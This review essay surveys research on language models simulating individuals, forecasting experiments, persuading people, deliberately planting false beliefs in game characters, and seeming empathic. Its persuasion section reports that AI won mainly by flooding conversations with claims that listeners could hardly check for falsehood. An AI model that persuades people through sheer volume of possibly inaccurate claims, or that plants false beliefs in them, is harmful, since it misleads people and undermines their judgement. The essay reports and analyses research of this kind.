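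Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated correlations across questions for each person, so this kind of general knowledge raises the score. In the newer version of that study, simulations given only demographic facts produced personality scores that had a correlation of 0.73 with people's real ones, yet their average error was the same as if they had given everyone the average score. So much of the correlation probably reflects what people in general are like. Adding the interview and survey answers brought the error about halfway down to the amount by which people's own answers vary when they are asked again, so the model had also learned something about the individuals.

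The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Park and colleagues used a newer model and asked mostly about politics, religion, family and work, which the interviews also covered. Peng and colleagues asked about unfamiliar situations. Park's simulations also lost their advantage when they had to predict choices in games, which had little to do with anything in the interviews. A current model seems able to fill in the gaps in a person's account of herself, but much worse at predicting how she would act in a situation she hasn't described.

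Training language models on human answers can improve their predictions of how a group's answers will be distributed. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies the best model had not seen, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26 per cent better than before the training. But a model can match a distribution perfectly without predicting who gave which answer. If 60 per cent of people answer yes, a model that answers yes at random 60 per cent of the time reproduces the group's distribution exactly, but its answer matches that of a randomly chosen person only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

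### Centaur and its critics

Psychologists usually write a separate mathematical model for each kind of decision. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to replace these with a single model, Centaur. They made it by training Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. In many of these experiments, people chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards, as if playing slot machines.

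The researchers tested Centaur on people whose choices were not in its training data. Using the instructions and everything the person had done so far, it estimated the probability of each possible next choice. Its predictions were better than those of the specialised models in all but one of the experiments that had such a model. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57 for the specialised models and 56 for Llama without the extra training. These percentages are converted from the researchers' scores. Centaur also predicted choices well in some experiments that were new to it, including one that replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets.

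Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur relied on patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. They tested it on four tasks after deleting the instructions or replacing them with an order to always choose the option labelled J. Its predictions got worse but were still better than the specialised models' on all four. Even when given only the list of past choices, Centaur did better than the specialised models on two of the four tasks.

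Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. The test with the false order is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Centaur's job was to predict a person who, according to the record, did not always choose J, so ignoring the order was sensible. The test with only a list of choices is stronger evidence. Someone who can predict a gambler's next bet from the last twenty, without knowing the game, has noticed a habit without learning the reasons behind it.

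Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory, but they matter less when it is used to predict behaviour.

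In one experiment, Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict how others would play economic games, a task human participants had already done. Centaur was right 64 per cent of the time about human players and 35 per cent of the time about an artificial one, similar to the participants' accuracy. This is a success for a simulation of people, but copying human guesses is unlikely to lead to better mindreading. Nobody seems to have asked people to compete with Centaur by studying the same records and predicting a stranger's next choice.

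### Forecasting experiments

Researchers have compared models directly with human forecasters on a different task, predicting the results of whole experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), writing in *Nature*, collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. In a typical experiment, some people read a message and others don't, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how each group would answer, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones.

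The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of published results can't explain the accuracy. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, GPT-4's forecasts of an experiment on emotions and gender had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. Since pooling normally improves forecasts, GPT-4 probably did better than the typical expert.

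GPT-4 was better at ranking effects than at judging their size. In a commentary on the *Nature* study, Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. He adds that combining its forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone. People's forecasts must therefore have contained information that GPT-4's lacked, or at least different errors.

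Newer models forecast the sizes of treatment effects fairly well. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of recent trials and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. Across 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's average error was 0.098 standard deviations, compared with 0.122 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers. The models also gave wider ranges for the effects that proved harder to predict. Vivalt compared the models with simple statistical benchmarks and not with human forecasters, so the study shows that the models are useful but doesn't show whether they are better than experts.

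A forecaster can predict an experiment's result exactly and still know nothing about any individual participant. Suppose a charity's letter raises the share of people who donate from 10 to 12 per cent. Someone who forecast that effect perfectly would still do best to guess that each recipient will not donate, and so would someone who thought the letter useless. The models' weaknesses suggest that they too mostly capture overall effects. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that GPT-4's predictions correlated poorly with differences in how demographic groups responded to the same treatment. GPT-4 also did poorly on field experiments, which observe people in everyday settings. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78 per cent accuracy on 276 field experiments, but more difficulty with those about ethnicity,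 social norms and ethical dilemmas. However, those experiments came from well-known economics papers, which may have been in a model's training data.

### Changing people's minds

Persuasion looks like a harder test of mindreading, because a good persuader seems to need to know what the listener cares about. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders over almost 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The researchers compared the change in participants' ratings with the change after a chat about something unrelated.

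| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations, but it produced no significant improvement. The study also looked for exceptional individuals, which most comparisons of people and machines do not do. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average. The statistical method pulls extreme estimates towards the group's average,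 which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, 3 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if everyone were as persuasive as the AI.

The AI won mainly by saying more. It averaged 294 words a message and replied almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. A typical AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well, and listeners could hardly tell which claims were false.

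Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might help, including that a longer list is more likely to contain an argument that suits the listener. If each claim has a 5 per cent chance of suiting the listener, 12 claims will include at least one suitable argument 46 per cent of the time, and 37 claims will do so 85 per cent of the time. A persuader who read the listener well enough to double each claim's chance would need only 18 claims to reach 85 per cent. A persuader who knows less about the listener can therefore compensate by making more claims.

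The AI may still have known something about its listeners. Even when held to human speed and length, it equalled some of the best debaters in the world, and it may have chosen its claims to answer what the other person had just written. But paying attention to the listener had no visible benefit in this setting, where human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more effective than those who relied on facts.

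Experiments that vary what a model knows about its listener give mixed results. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online with either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 knew facts such as its opponent's age, education and politics, the odds that the opponent would move towards its position were 81 per cent higher than with a human debater, though this estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 26 to 161 per cent. Without those facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage. In a much larger study of nearly 77,000 people, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and others found that personalisation added little to persuasion compared with how developers trained and instructed the model.

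These experiments test only a crude kind of modelling, because age and politics are a poor substitute for knowing what a listener currently believes. Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) designed a persuasion task in which the persuader had to find out what the target knew and wanted before deciding which facts to reveal. People did better than o1-preview, but the model did better when the researchers supplied the target's preferences in advance. It could use this information to plan, but it was less likely than people to ask the questions needed to get it.

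The AI also persuaded people to give more money than professional fundraisers did. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, and a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised them by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers found no lasting effect of either on donations. We might expect someone with real insight into a person to change that person's mind more permanently, but people also forget ordinary good arguments.

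### Planting a belief without saying anything

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of persuasion without argument, so a model can't succeed just by saying more. The test adapts the false-belief task. In effect, the player has to make Maxi believe his chocolate is in the wrong cupboard, rather than say where he thinks it is. The player can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, and to succeed must send Maxi out before moving the chocolate and keep him away afterwards. In harder tasks, the player must create several beliefs at once, or a belief about another character's belief.

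GPT-5 achieved about 80 per cent of the goals that involved false beliefs. The 40 human participants attempted 15 tasks each. They did significantly worse than GPT-5 and about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which succeeded on just under half. GPT-5 was also about as good at producing beliefs as it was at answering questions about them. This is encouraging evidence of what Riemer and colleagues call functional theory of mind.

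People could probably do better than the human score. The participants were online workers, paid £9 an hour, who had passed only two simple screening tasks. They performed more consistently than GPT-5 when the setting changed, for example from a hotel to a military base. The characters were also extremely easy to manage, because they went wherever the player sent them and believed whatever they last saw. A real Maxi might wonder why someone kept asking him to leave the kitchen.

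### Feeling understood

Readers often find a model's replies to people in distress more caring than those of human experts. John Ayers and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer 195 medical questions that doctors had already answered on a public internet forum. Health professionals who did not know who had written each reply rated 45 per cent of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with under 5 per cent of the doctors'. But ChatGPT's replies were about four times as long, and the doctors were volunteers answering strangers, with little reason to write more than the medical facts.

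The length of a reply probably affects how well people feel understood, as it affects persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues forced their AI to write short, slow messages, people's ratings of how well it had understood them fell by 6.8 points out of 100, although the models had not changed. People may reasonably take a long, detailed reply as a sign of attention, but a machine can produce one in a second.

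Readers' ratings of a reply also depend on who they think wrote it. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak had people describe a difficult situation and receive a reply. AI-written replies made participants feel more heard than human-written ones, but participants felt less heard if they believed the reply came from AI. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in nine studies with more than 6,000 people. Participants rated AI-written replies as more empathic and supportive when they were labeled as written by a human.

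Telling readers that an AI wrote a reply doesn't always remove its advantage. Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) had outside readers compare AI replies with those of trained crisis responders. The readers rated the AI replies as more compassionate even when they knew which ones the AI had written. This is compatible with the findings of Rubin and colleagues, who compared two labels on the same kind of text, whereas Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared different texts. A label can lower an AI reply's score and still leave it above the human reply's score. The readers in Ovsyannikova's study were also judging comfort meant for someone else, and a person in trouble may care more about whether anyone is really there.

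Readers feel less understood when the label changes, even though the reply's wording, and therefore its accuracy about their situation, stays the same. Feeling understood therefore differs from being understood accurately. Part of the comfort must come from believing that another person has spent time on the reply and cares about the outcome.

People can also feel understood by words that would fit almost anyone. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality assessment, which each of them thought was individual. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Similarly, few people who write about their troubles would disagree with a reply such as "it sounds as though you have been carrying this alone".

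Yin and colleagues tested accuracy separately by comparing guesses about people's emotions with what those people reported, and the AI's guesses were better than the human responders'. Like the transcript study by Oded and colleagues, this suggests that models can infer feelings from text very well. It doesn't show that their accuracy comforted people. Yin and colleagues offer another explanation, that the AI concentrated on emotional support while people were quicker to give practical advice. An experimenter could separate the effects of accuracy and warmth by sending some participants a warm reply to somebody else's similar problem. If they felt almost as well understood as participants who got replies to their own problems, most of the effect would come from warmth.

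### Long acquaintance, other cultures and resistance

These studies mostly involve brief contact between strangers. Park and colleagues interviewed each person once and checked the answers after two weeks. A friend of twenty years might predict someone's answers to a political survey less accurately than their simulation does, but predict her reaction to losing her job much better. *Identity from the Outside* notes that the original study did not include judges who knew the participants well or follow people over time. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger may not be more persuasive than someone the listener already knows and trusts.

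The evidence also comes largely from the United States and Britain. Park and colleagues worked only in English and leave open whether their method would succeed in other languages and cultures. Models are trained on a great deal of text by and about Americans, so an American sample shows them at their best. They might do much worse in a community whose members write little online and whose reasons for refusing a gift, for example, rarely appear in print. Human outsiders would struggle there too, so a useful test would compare models with both visitors and people who grew up in the community.

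None of these experiments gave people a reason to resist being modelled. Park's participants had nothing to gain by misleading the interviewer, and Slater's characters could not refuse an instruction. Outside the laboratory, people change their behaviour in response to attempts to predict it. A shopper who learns that a website offers discounts to customers who hesitate will start to hesitate. The website then has to distinguish customers who are really undecided from those who are pretending. The man who always orders the other drink showed that an announced prediction can defeat itself, but people can also work against an unannounced prediction once they notice how the machine treats them.
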